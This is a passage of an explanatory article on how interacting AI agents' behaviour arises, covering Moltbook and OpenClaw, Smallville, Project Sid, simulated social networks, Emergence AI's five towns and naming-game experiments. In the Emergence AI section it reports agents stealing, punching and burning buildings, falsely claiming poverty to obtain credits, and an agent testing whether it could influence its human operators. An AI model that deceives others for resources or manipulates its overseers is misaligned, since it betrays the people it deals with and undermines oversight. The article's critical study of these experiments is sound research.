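# Emergent and Prompted Behaviour Among Interacting AI Agents

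## What shapes the behaviour of an AI agent among other agents

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with memory and tools, so that it can act repeatedly without a new human request each time. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct it privately. Researchers have put groups of agents into simulated towns and laboratory games since about 2023, and since January 2026 members of the public have sent their own agents to social networks made for them. Agents have appeared to found religions, agree on conventions, form cliques and draft charters. Reports of such behaviour usually leave open its attribution, meaning where a post or pattern came from. It may have come from contact with other agents, or from influences already in place before the agents met, such as an operator's instructions, a platform's suggestions or the model's training.

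The best-known of the networks is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and humans may watch but not take part. Schlicht wanted a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Fortune (2026). Within days the press was writing about a lobster religion and anti-human manifestos on the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced these viral themes mostly to accounts with signs of human prompting. Meta bought the site in March. That spring it had over 200,000 agents with a verified human owner, 2 million posts and 15 million comments, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

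### The text an agent works from

A language model continues the text it receives and keeps nothing between calls. Training fixes its general tendencies. Everything specific to the situation (who the agent is supposed to be, what it did yesterday, what another agent has just posted) has to be supplied in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time.

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. An OpenClaw agent already has a lot of text in its context before it reads any posts. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on desktop computers, captured a system prompt, the standing text that comes before any conversation, that was over 33,000 characters long. About 414 of its 675 lines came from seven files in the agent's own folder. OpenClaw inserts these files again on every turn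 and cuts short any that are longer than a limit, 20,000 characters by default, according to an appendix to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The table lists these seven files, the agent's memory file and two files that Moltbook supplies.

| File | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The persona: character, tone, limits | OpenClaw's developers by default; the operator can rewrite it |
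| AGENTS.md | Working rules, including how to use memory | OpenClaw's developers by default; operator and agent can add to it |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, self-description, emoji | Operator or agent |
| USER.md | The operator's name, pronouns, time zone, interests | Operator or agent |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on cameras, speakers and other devices | Operator or agent |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for periodic check-ins | Operator or agent |
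| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the first conversation, which the agent then deletes | OpenClaw's developers |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term notes | The agent |
| SKILL.md (Moltbook's) | How to join and take part | Moltbook |
| heartbeat.md (Moltbook's) | What to do at each visit | Moltbook |

Nine of the thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook used the default version of SOUL.md, the persona file, unchanged. It begins with the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring, and it also includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." In the default AGENTS.md, the folder is called "home" and the first-run script a "birth certificate". So an agent that posts about waking without a past has similar sentences in its context whenever it writes, even if its operator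 never edited the files.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and risk on Moltbook, concludes from these files that the human creator determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, though it acknowledges that some operators leave their agents a lot of latitude. The conclusion fits an operator who has written a detailed persona. If the operator kept the defaults, OpenClaw's developers wrote most of the character, and the operator may never have looked at it.

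The files also change. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code, found that the model writes its own notes, rereads them in later sessions and can edit the files that load at the start. Something an agent reads on Moltbook can therefore become part of the text it loads at the start of later sessions. The agent can also rewrite its persona file, SOUL.md, though the default version includes an instruction to tell the user if it does. Wilson and colleagues blocked write access to this file to keep their agents' characters from drifting.

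The operator's private messages can also shape what an agent posts. By default, an OpenClaw agent makes its periodic check-ins in its main session, where it also chats with its operator. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* estimates that a check-in can include roughly 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation history, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens if the operator chooses a fresh session for each check-in. If an operator spends the evening discussing Buddhism with the agent, that discussion will be part of the text from which the agent writes a post at midnight, even if the operator never asked for one.

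### One heartbeat on Moltbook

A human starts the process of joining Moltbook by sending an agent a one-line instruction to read the platform's SKILL.md and follow it. The agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the human posts on X to prove ownership. These steps appear on Moltbook's homepage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. SKILL.md is part of the platform instructions, the text that a platform gives every agent on how to take part.

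In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to work out what happens when an agent joins. The agent adds an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md requiring it to regularly fetch a second file, also called heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. Moltbook's staff can therefore change what tens of thousands of agents do by editing one file, without any operator having to agree or even notice. On 5 February they shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes.

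The heartbeat itself is a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. On Moltbook one cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The timer fires, by default every 30 minutes. OpenClaw sends the model a fixed message, as if the user had typed it, which begins "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly."
2. The model receives this message along with the persona file, the other workspace files and, unless the operator has changed the settings, the earlier conversation with the operator.
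3. The agent finds the Moltbook entry in its checklist, sees that enough time has passed since the last visit, and fetches the current heartbeat.md.
4. It requests the feed. Other agents' new posts now enter its context, for the first time in the cycle.
5. It works through the checklist. Wilson and colleagues wrote their own version for their agents, with these steps: answer comments on your posts, read the 25 newest posts, find three of interest, comment, upvote, follow, and post "if inspired".
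6. If it posts, it may have to solve an arithmetic problem in garbled text before the post becomes visible. Moltbook added this check in February to keep humans out.
7. It records the time of the visit, along with any notes for its memory, and stops until the timer fires again. When nothing needs doing, it returns a short acknowledgement that OpenClaw throws away.

The model makes some choices, such as which three posts to answer and what to write, but it looks for three posts because the checklist requires it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no memory across sessions. This seems to conflict with OpenClaw's defaults, though an operator can run an agent that way.

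An operator can also intervene in the cycle. OpenClaw has a command that immediately wakes the agent with a message the operator has written, and the operator can also ask for a post in an ordinary chat message. Li notes that anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name without using a model. The resulting post does not show which of these methods was used.

### Four sources of behaviour

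Behaviour is *prompted* when its content comes from an operator's or researcher's instructions. A clear example is an agent that disagrees with everybody because its persona file describes it as a contrarian.

Behaviour is *platform-suggested* when its content comes from the platform's instructions. Moltbook's instructions, for example, advised agents to "be the friend who shows up". Suggestions can also be less deliberate. Every posting example in the archived copies of the instructions sent the post to the "general" submolt, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63.4% of all posts. Automated messages for minting a cryptocurrency inflated that figure. Without them the share drops to about 23%, so the examples can account for only part of the crowding.

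A *trained-in tendency* is something a model tends to do because of its training, whether or not other agents are present. Fortune attributed much of the behaviour on Moltbook to such a tendency, saying that models write like forum users when put on a forum because they train on Reddit and similar forums. This is plausible, but Fortune didn't test it.

*Emergent* behaviour is a group pattern that arises from interaction, is not written in any agent's instructions, and does not appear when the same agents run alone. If a hundred agents produce the same reflection on consciousness, but each would have written it alone, the pattern is not emergent.

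Real cases tend to involve several influences at once. The default files, for example, appear among the operator's instructions, but someone else wrote them, and how an agent acts on a line like "have opinions" depends on its training. Asking the agent does not help much to separate these influences. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study based on interviews with Moltbook operators, six participants passed a set of questions to their agents and returned the answers unedited. One agent described its posts as "something we built together" with its human. That may be accurate, but a model with a persona file about partnership in its context might write the same thing, and the file would have influenced both the posts and the explanation of them.

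Operators often report that nobody told their agent to do what it did. If true, this rules out prompted behaviour but none of the other three sources. Such a report is weak evidence even against prompting, because an operator can forget a line in a persona file or fail to connect last week's conversation with today's post.

### The example of "my human"

In Moltbook's first days, a large share of agents called their operators "my human". To a visitor, the phrase looked like community slang. Li counted it as one of six viral phenomena and found it in 17.2% of posts made before a security breach took the site offline at the start of February.

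The wording was in Moltbook's own instructions. SKILL.md, which every agent read on joining, suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so Li classed the phrase as platform-suggested. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, which Wilson and colleagues reprint, also refers to "your human" several times, for instance in a reminder to check the weather in case "your human might go out". Their copy dates from April 2026 and the January text may have differed, but the platform's suggestion is enough to explain the phrase. Thousands of agents repeating words they had all read is not evidence of a shared culture, since each could have used the phrase without ever meeting another agent.

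After the site came back, the share fell to 4.4%. Li attributes the fall to a temporary disruption of the automated suggestions, but a change in the mix of content may also have contributed. By Li's count, promotional material rose from 21% of posts at the end of January to 28% after the restart, which left a smaller share for everything else. Li also found that only 0.33% of posts in the whole dataset told the kind of story that Moltbook had suggested, about helping one's human. The phrase was far more common than the topic, so agents seem to have taken up the vocabulary and used it to write about other things.

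Agents may still have picked the phrase up from one another. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from 6 February that mocks "every 'my human gave me freedom' post" and notes that agents write them while their humans are off duty. Whoever was behind it was reacting to a genre that already existed on the site. Evidence that the phrase itself spread would have to come from agents whose files never contained it and who began using it after reading other agents' posts.

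### Comparisons that separate the sources

Researchers can detect prompted or platform-suggested behaviour by changing the instructions and holding everything else fixed. Moltbook's staff have come close to this by publicly editing the site's instructions to agents, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six of the edits. Around 1 March the staff rewrote the whole visiting checklist and included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The rewrite also made upvoting an explicit step, which SKILL.md had long recommended to little effect, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that agents follow the checklist and ignore advice given elsewhere. The fall in posting is large enough to take seriously, but there were only four days of data after the rewrite, many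 lines changed together, and no group of agents stayed on the old version for comparison. The rise in upvoting is too small to count as evidence.

Testing whether a tendency comes from training requires changing the model. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead call "model-driven" whatever stayed the same through all six edits, such as the agents' flattering tone and similar profiles. That inference is weak because the edits mostly concerned how often and where agents post. The default persona file may well have stayed the same too, and it could produce similar profiles in any model. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of the model directly. With identical files, an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words per post or comment, and one on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 averaged 96. When they kept one model and varied the persona file, the averages ranged from 9 to 261 words. They ran a single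 agent in each condition for one week, so some of these differences may come from what each agent happened to find in its feed, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 9 and 261.

Running an agent alone, with the same files and schedule but an empty feed, shows whether a behaviour depends on other agents. If the agent still writes about waking without memories, for example, other agents were not the cause. This test can't show whether the behaviour comes from the persona file or from training, so it works best alongside runs with a different model or a blank persona.

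To test whether a group pattern depends on interaction, researchers can run the same agents in isolation. If a hundred agents in conversation all settle on the same name for an object, and a hundred isolated agents also choose that name, the convention came from a preference they already had. Researchers can run this comparison on agents they control. For other people's agents on a live network, they have only the public record, so they usually compare it with a null model, a version of the data in which the links between agents are broken, for example by shuffling who replied to whom. A pattern that survives the shuffling did not depend on who replied to whom. If the pattern disappears, researchers still have to rule out other causes, because agents that read the same instructions and run on the same schedule can look coordinated without having influenced each other.

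## Simulated towns and societies

In a simulation, researchers write each agent's persona, build the environment the agents live in, and observe what they do. Unlike anyone studying Moltbook, these researchers know what every agent started with and can read every message, so they can separate what they wrote in from what followed. The prompts are often in an appendix, and their details can considerably change what a result means.

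### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known simulation, Smallville, a town in the style of the video game The Sims. Its 25 agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships, and the program split it into starting memories.

To give each agent a past, the program kept a list, in plain English, of everything the agent did or observed. Before each decision it scored every memory on the list and copied the highest-scoring ones into the model's context. The score was the sum of three numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

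score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved it. The model rates importance from 1, for events like brushing one's teeth, to 10, for events like a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

Two or three times per game day, the program also prompted the model to list general questions that the agent's 100 latest memories could answer, then to answer them, and stored the answers as new memories. Park and colleagues call this reflection. The model also outlined a plan for the agent's day, then divided it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When the agent observed something, the program prompted the model to decide whether the agent should react or keep to its plan. When two agents talked, both stored the conversation, so either could mention it later to someone else.

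The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café, and another, Sam Moore, the intention of running for mayor. After two game days, they asked all 25 agents about both. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy, counting Isabella and Sam themselves. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard the news. Five of the twelve agents that Isabella's invitation had reached came to the party. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go on the day.

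The researchers specified somewhat more than the abstract suggests. It describes all this as starting from "a single user-specified notion" that one agent wants to throw a party, but Maria's persona also included a crush on Klaus, whom she invited to the party. The description of John Lin, a pharmacist, mentions that he and his colleague Tom Moreno "like to discuss local politics together", and one of the paper's examples of news spreading is a conversation between them about Sam's chances. The model's training probably helped as well. Park and colleagues suspected that it had made the agents too polite and cooperative, which would make it easier to recruit helpers for a party. Training also had odder effects, such as one agent crediting her neighbour Adam Smith with writing *Wealth of Nations*.

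The party itself was therefore prompted. Its spread was emergent in a modest sense, because nobody had specified who would hear about it, and an agent running alone could not have found out. Park and colleagues also found that the share of agent pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. They report a single run of the town, so these figures don't show how far the news would usually travel.

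The researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the agents to see what depended on them. They took agents from the end of the two days, blocked access to some of their memories, and interviewed them with questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" A hundred people ranked the answers by believability. On the resulting scale, the full agents scored 29.9, agents without reflection 26.9, and agents without reflection or planning 25.6. Agents with no access to the memory list scored 21.2, slightly below the 23.0 of human crowd workers who answered in the agents' voices.

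These ablations support a claim about how believable the agents' answers were, but they can't show that the party depended on reflection or planning, because every version of an agent drew on the same two days of the full agents' activity. Park and colleagues chose not to re-run the town without each component because the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare.

### Project Sid

Altera, a company that builds AI agents, re-ran its simulated societies with some components removed. Its report *Project Sid* (2024) covers groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent had several modules running at the same time, including ones for memory, goals, speech and awareness of other agents. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules, so that an agent would not promise someone a pickaxe and then do something else.

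The experiment on specialised roles comes closest to emergence. Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes and gave them all the same two character traits, the same list of nearby places and the same goal, which was to survive together and create an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, each agent reconsidered its current subgoal, using a prompt that included a summary of what the others were doing. The agents took up different jobs, such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions fitted their jobs, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences. When Altera removed the module for social awareness, the agents chose similar jobs to one another and did not stick to them.

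Nobody had told any particular agent to be a farmer, and the division of labour disappeared when the agents could not take account of each other, which is good evidence that it depended on interaction. The range of jobs came more from the instructions. The list of places included farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which already suggests farming and mining. When Altera changed the shared goal to a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and when it changed the goal to an artistic society, curators and collectors did. The prompt also required agents to keep their subgoal until they had achieved it, which favours stable roles. If the agents without social awareness had the same instruction, however, it was not enough by itself.

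Removing a whole module may deprive an agent of more than information about its neighbours, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of that information. Altera could have kept the module and given it summaries of agents from a different village. If the agents had still divided up the work sensibly, knowledge of their actual neighbours would not have been the cause.

In another experiment, 25 agents lived under a law that taxed 20% of their possessions. Altera added three influencers, instructed through their personas to argue for lower taxes or, in other runs, for higher ones. An election manager agent collected opinions on the law, turned them into amendments and held a vote. The new law took effect halfway through the 20-minute run. Altera ran each version four times.

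Before the vote, the agents paid roughly 20% in tax whichever side the influencers were on. Afterwards they paid less in the runs with anti-tax influencers and more in the runs with pro-tax ones. In one anti-tax run, the vote cut the rate to 5–10%, the range given as right in an anti-tax influencer's persona, and payments fell to 9%. When Altera let the agents vote but kept the old law in force, payments did not change. The influencers therefore seem to have affected payments by changing the law, not only by persuading agents to pay less. With the social, goal and grounding modules removed, payments rose after the vote whether the influencers were for or against the tax.

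The experiment is a well-controlled demonstration of how a planted opinion can change agents' behaviour through a vote. Altera supplied the dispute, the voting procedure and the favoured tax rate. Every run included influencers, so the experiment does not show whether the other agents would have changed the law on their own.

The planted religion was Pastafarianism, a real parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera placed 20 priests among 500 agents, with personas that described them as determined to convert as many people as possible. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned pasta or spaghetti, so an agent that told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a convert. Agents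 could go from indirect to direct convert but never lose either status, so the total could not fall. The result shows that talk about the religion spread beyond the priests, but not whether any agent adopted it.

In the same run, Altera also tracked topics it had not introduced. Environmental themes were popular in one town and pranks in another, which Altera presents as separate local cultures. But the agents' personalities were randomly generated and each town started with only about 33 agents, so one town may have started with more agents inclined to play pranks. Altera did only one run, and could have tested this explanation by assigning the same agents to different towns and starting again.

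Similar caution applies to a four-hour simulation of 50 agents in which introverts ended up with fewer social connections than extroverts. Altera lists this among phenomena that smaller groups could not have revealed, but the introverts' descriptions included that trait from the start.

### A polarised social network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network with 500 users, most often using GPT-4o mini. They took the users' ages, incomes, religions, party loyalties and other traits from a survey of American voters, and had a language model turn these into biographies. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

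The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of links between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It is 0 when the two are equal and −1 when all links stay within groups. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of links were within groups. Attention was very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but this correlation was weak (0.11 on average, and close to zero in one run).

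The main version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation had a simple recommendation algorithm, although they write that these patterns arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the program favoured popular posts when it picked the strangers' posts. One of the six interventions removed this popularity rule and showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Party sorting did not decrease, so it did not depend on the rule. Inequality fell sharply, and the largest follower count went from 203 to 56 on average.

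The other interventions changed less:

- Favouring posts with few reposts made attention somewhat more equal but left party sorting as it was.
- Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect on anything.
- Favouring posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned moved the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, the largest improvement in sorting. It also concentrated attention on a small number of posts.
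- Hiding follower and repost counts made hardly any difference to the structure of the network.
- Hiding biographies when users decided whom to follow had little effect either.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may lie in the basic architecture of social media, where emotional reposting determines who becomes visible and gains followers. The results from the time-ordered feed support this conclusion for inequality, which fell when the feed broke the link between popularity and visibility. No persona contained an instruction to make a few users famous, so the inequality is a fairly good candidate for emergence.

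The case for party sorting is weaker. Party loyalty was written into every partisan user's persona, and a model playing a committed Republican may choose to follow Republicans from the start. In that case, each agent would show the same preference alone, and the divided network would just be the sum of 500 such choices. Larooij and Törnberg could have tested this by showing each persona the same fixed set of accounts, outside any network, and recording whom it followed. They repeated the main simulation with two other models and got similar patterns, which rules out a quirk of GPT-4o mini but not a tendency that all three models learned from human writing about politics.

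Later work also suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) re-ran a different group's echo-chamber simulation and found that showing agents opposing views instead of views like their own strongly reduced polarisation. That simulation tracked changes in opinion, not who followed whom, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general rule about exposure to opposing views. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarisation in such simulations to how researchers construct the personas.

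*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of the field by Larooij and Törnberg, found that researchers rarely validated their simulations adequately against real behaviour, which leaves it unclear whether the results apply to human users. One recent exception is *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which simulated 13,835 users and found that three ways of promoting news all increased engagement with it. The paper compared one of the three with an experiment on people and found an effect in the same direction. Such agreement makes a simulation more useful for predicting what people will do, but it doesn't show whether the agents' behaviour came from interaction, since a model could reproduce the human result from its training alone.

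### Five towns with different models

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI built five copies of a town, each with ten agents, and ran them for 15 days. The text was the same in every town, but the model varied, with four towns each using a single model and the fifth using a mixture. Angelo (2026) covered the outcome for Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, under a headline that included the claims that Claude was the safest and that Grok "went extinct within 4 days".

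The table combines figures from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and its technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). A crime is any successful use of the tools for punching an agent, stealing credits or setting fire to a building. The last column counts messages in which an agent claimed to have run out of credits when the town's accounts showed it had some left.

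| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | False claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |

Each row describes one run that the company considered representative. The company ran every town "several times" and says the overall outcome was consistent, but it has not published the number of runs. The figures for the mixed town are also inconsistent, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352.

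A low crime count can mean different things. The GPT-5 mini agents committed few crimes but did little to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. The Claude agents committed none but sent 18 false pleas for credits, the most of any group. These came from a handful of episodes, because an agent often sent the same plea to several others. The Claude agents also survived to the end, so they had more time to lie than the Grok agents.

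#### The instructions

The announcement mentions explicit prohibitions on theft, violence and arson. Akkil and colleagues reprint the prompts, which are more ambiguous. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed ways to restore it, such as writing good blog posts or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence described physical violence as criminal. Agents also needed credits to recharge their energy, with the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". The prompt explained how to steal credits but described theft as illegal and risky. The arson tool came with the advice to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

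Some of the ten roles encouraged conflict further. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was told "You manufacture productive conflict" and could use physical confrontations to do so. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to "take what you can". Flora, the resource strategist, was told to use her resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals".

The agents' words reflect these instructions. On the first day in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back, saying "punch the complacency out!" Anchor's role description includes the sentence "Complacency is the enemy". Within 90 minutes Flora had threatened Anchor and stolen from him. The fight depended on interaction, because each agent was responding to the other, but much of the motive came from their roles.

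The same is true of the peaceful Claude town, whose agents passed twelve measures on the first day and added 32 articles to the constitution over the run. The first measure that Akkil and colleagues list is Flora's "Inaction Tax". Flora's role description included instructions to propose taxes and to aim for an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive". Another measure required public research claims to be testable. The constitution that Emergence AI had written already required a verifiable artefact or repeatable demonstration for any claim of discovery, and it included an invitation to propose amendments. The agents developed these ideas, but they started from the role descriptions and constitution they had been given.

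Emergence AI also highlights an agent called Mira that began treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether billboard posts could influence them. The company says it did not explicitly program this behaviour. However, Mira's role description opens with an instruction to run social experiments on agents, so the only new step was including humans.

#### Emergence or training

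All five towns had the same roles and rules, so the roles can't explain why one had 683 crimes and another had none. The models most likely differ in tendencies they learned in training, since the gaps were this large and repeated runs had similar outcomes. Akkil and colleagues partly support this conclusion, writing that a high count under identical rules points to the model. Elsewhere they caution that their observations are not causal claims about the models, and that they used cheaper versions rather than each company's best.

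The models may also differ mainly in how they handle conflicting instructions, rather than in a general tendency toward crime, because the prompt offered violence as a way to meet a need and then forbade it. Emergence AI did not run the simulation without the suggestion about punching. If the Gemini agents had become peaceful without it, the wording would have mattered as much as the model.

The company would have needed to run the same agents alone or among harmless scripted neighbours to find out whether the crime waves were emergent. The mixed town comes closest to this test, because agents with the same model had different neighbours there. The next table shows crimes as a percentage of all actions.

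| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Gemini agents behaved much the same in both settings, which is consistent with a tendency of the model itself. The Grok agents committed far fewer crimes in mixed company, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful agents around them restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and Gemini agents held the roles of conflict mediator and resource strategist. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, so part of the drop may come from the change in roles. The roles don't explain everything, since the Gemini conflict mediator committed only three crimes, while Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 in the paper's breakdown.

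Emergence AI draws a broad conclusion from a small change in Claude's behaviour. In its announcement, it says Claude agents adopted coercive tactics in the mixed town and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three actions by one agent, Kade, out of more than 4,000. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. Nobody had burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town. The episode shows that a Claude agent may retaliate when provoked. It might have done so on the first day, before it could learn norms from other agents.

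### What watching a town can establish

This design works well for tracing how an idea spreads. Altera knew that only 20 agents began with the religion, so it could map which conversation first exposed each of the others to it. Simulations also let researchers test whether a pattern depends on a particular component, provided they rerun the whole society without it, as Altera did.

Researchers have removed agents' modules more readily than their instructions. None of these four projects tested its main result with blank personas, although Altera's run with 30 identical villagers came close. Without that comparison, a simulation can show that a party, a tax revolt or a religion spreads once someone has introduced it, but not that agents would have come up with it themselves.

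Leaving the content out of the prompts would not fully solve this problem, because the models' training data includes text about parties, taxes and religions. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents "cannot simulate de novo emergence of societal innovations" because they run on models trained on existing human knowledge. A better test is a task with no familiar right answer, such as agreeing on an arbitrary name for something.

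## Experiments with few instructions

If researchers give agents no characters, town or group goal, and the agents still end up using the same name, the researchers cannot have written that outcome into the prompt. But the agents always have some instructions, such as the rules of the game and the list of options, and the model's training also remains, so researchers still have to test agents alone for comparison.

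### The naming game

The naming game began as a mathematical model of how a population can settle on a shared word with nobody in charge, and researchers later played it with human volunteers. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli played it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three generations of Meta's Llama.

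At each step, the program picks two agents at random. Both receive the same ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent, and each picks one without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The prompt lists the agent's last five interactions and includes an instruction to maximise its own points. It describes a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2" and mentions neither the population nor the change of partners. The agents are therefore prompted to match a partner but not to reach agreement among all 24.

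A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how the game proceeds. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the percentages below, which are how often Llama 3.1 made each choice.

1. Agents A and B meet with empty memories. Each has a 50.8% chance of choosing M. Suppose A chooses Q and B chooses M, so both lose 50 points.
2. A next meets C, whose only previous game was a match on M. After its failure, A switches to M with a probability of 95.1%, and C stays with M with a probability of 99.0%. They will probably match and gain 100 points each.
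3. A now remembers one failure with Q and one success with M. In its third game it chooses M practically every time.
4. B has also reacted to its failure, and has a 99.5% chance of switching to Q. If it then meets an agent that is using Q, it will probably settle there.

For a while, some agents use one letter and some use the other. But agents using the less common letter fail more often, so they switch more often, and the more common one takes over. When agents chose from ten letters, populations running on three of the models reached a shared convention by about the fifteenth round, while those on Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

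This result fits the definition of emergent behaviour well, because a lone agent cannot have a convention and no agent had instructions to agree with the other 23. The result is still modest, since the payoffs gave every pair of agents a reason to match.

### A preference that single agents did not have

If the letters Q and M were interchangeable, each should win about half the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose between the two, 10,000 times for most models, and then ran 40 populations on each model.

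| Model | Agents with no memory choosing M | Populations settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the figures for single agents differs significantly from 50%. Single Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q, yet every Llama 3 population settled on M. The paper reports a group bias for all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Its populations split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

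The bias comes from how the model reacts to its history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner playing M switches to M 93.6% of the time, but one that has matched on M and then meets a partner playing Q switches to Q only 84.1% of the time. Differences like this add up over many meetings. By an agent's third game, its overall chance of choosing M has risen to 56.3%.

Researchers can measure these reactions without a group, because they can give one agent any history they like. In that sense the preference was already in the model, but a test with an empty memory could not reveal it. The group contributes the histories that bring it out. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is not needed to produce a bias, since a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed one between two random strings.

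In the same study, Llama 3 agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and their populations settled on A. The agents already shared this preference, so they would have agreed on A without interacting.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. With two words and five remembered interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted the model's choice probabilities for each memory and had simple simulated agents choose words using those probabilities, which made very large populations practical. The results closely matched runs with the actual models.

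Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Group size also affected which word won. In small groups, early luck could decide the winner. As groups grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. This happened at sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Two large populations running on the same model could therefore adopt the same custom without any contact. However, every population in the study used a single model, and mixed populations may behave differently.

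### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then added a committed minority of agents scripted to always play the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
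| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
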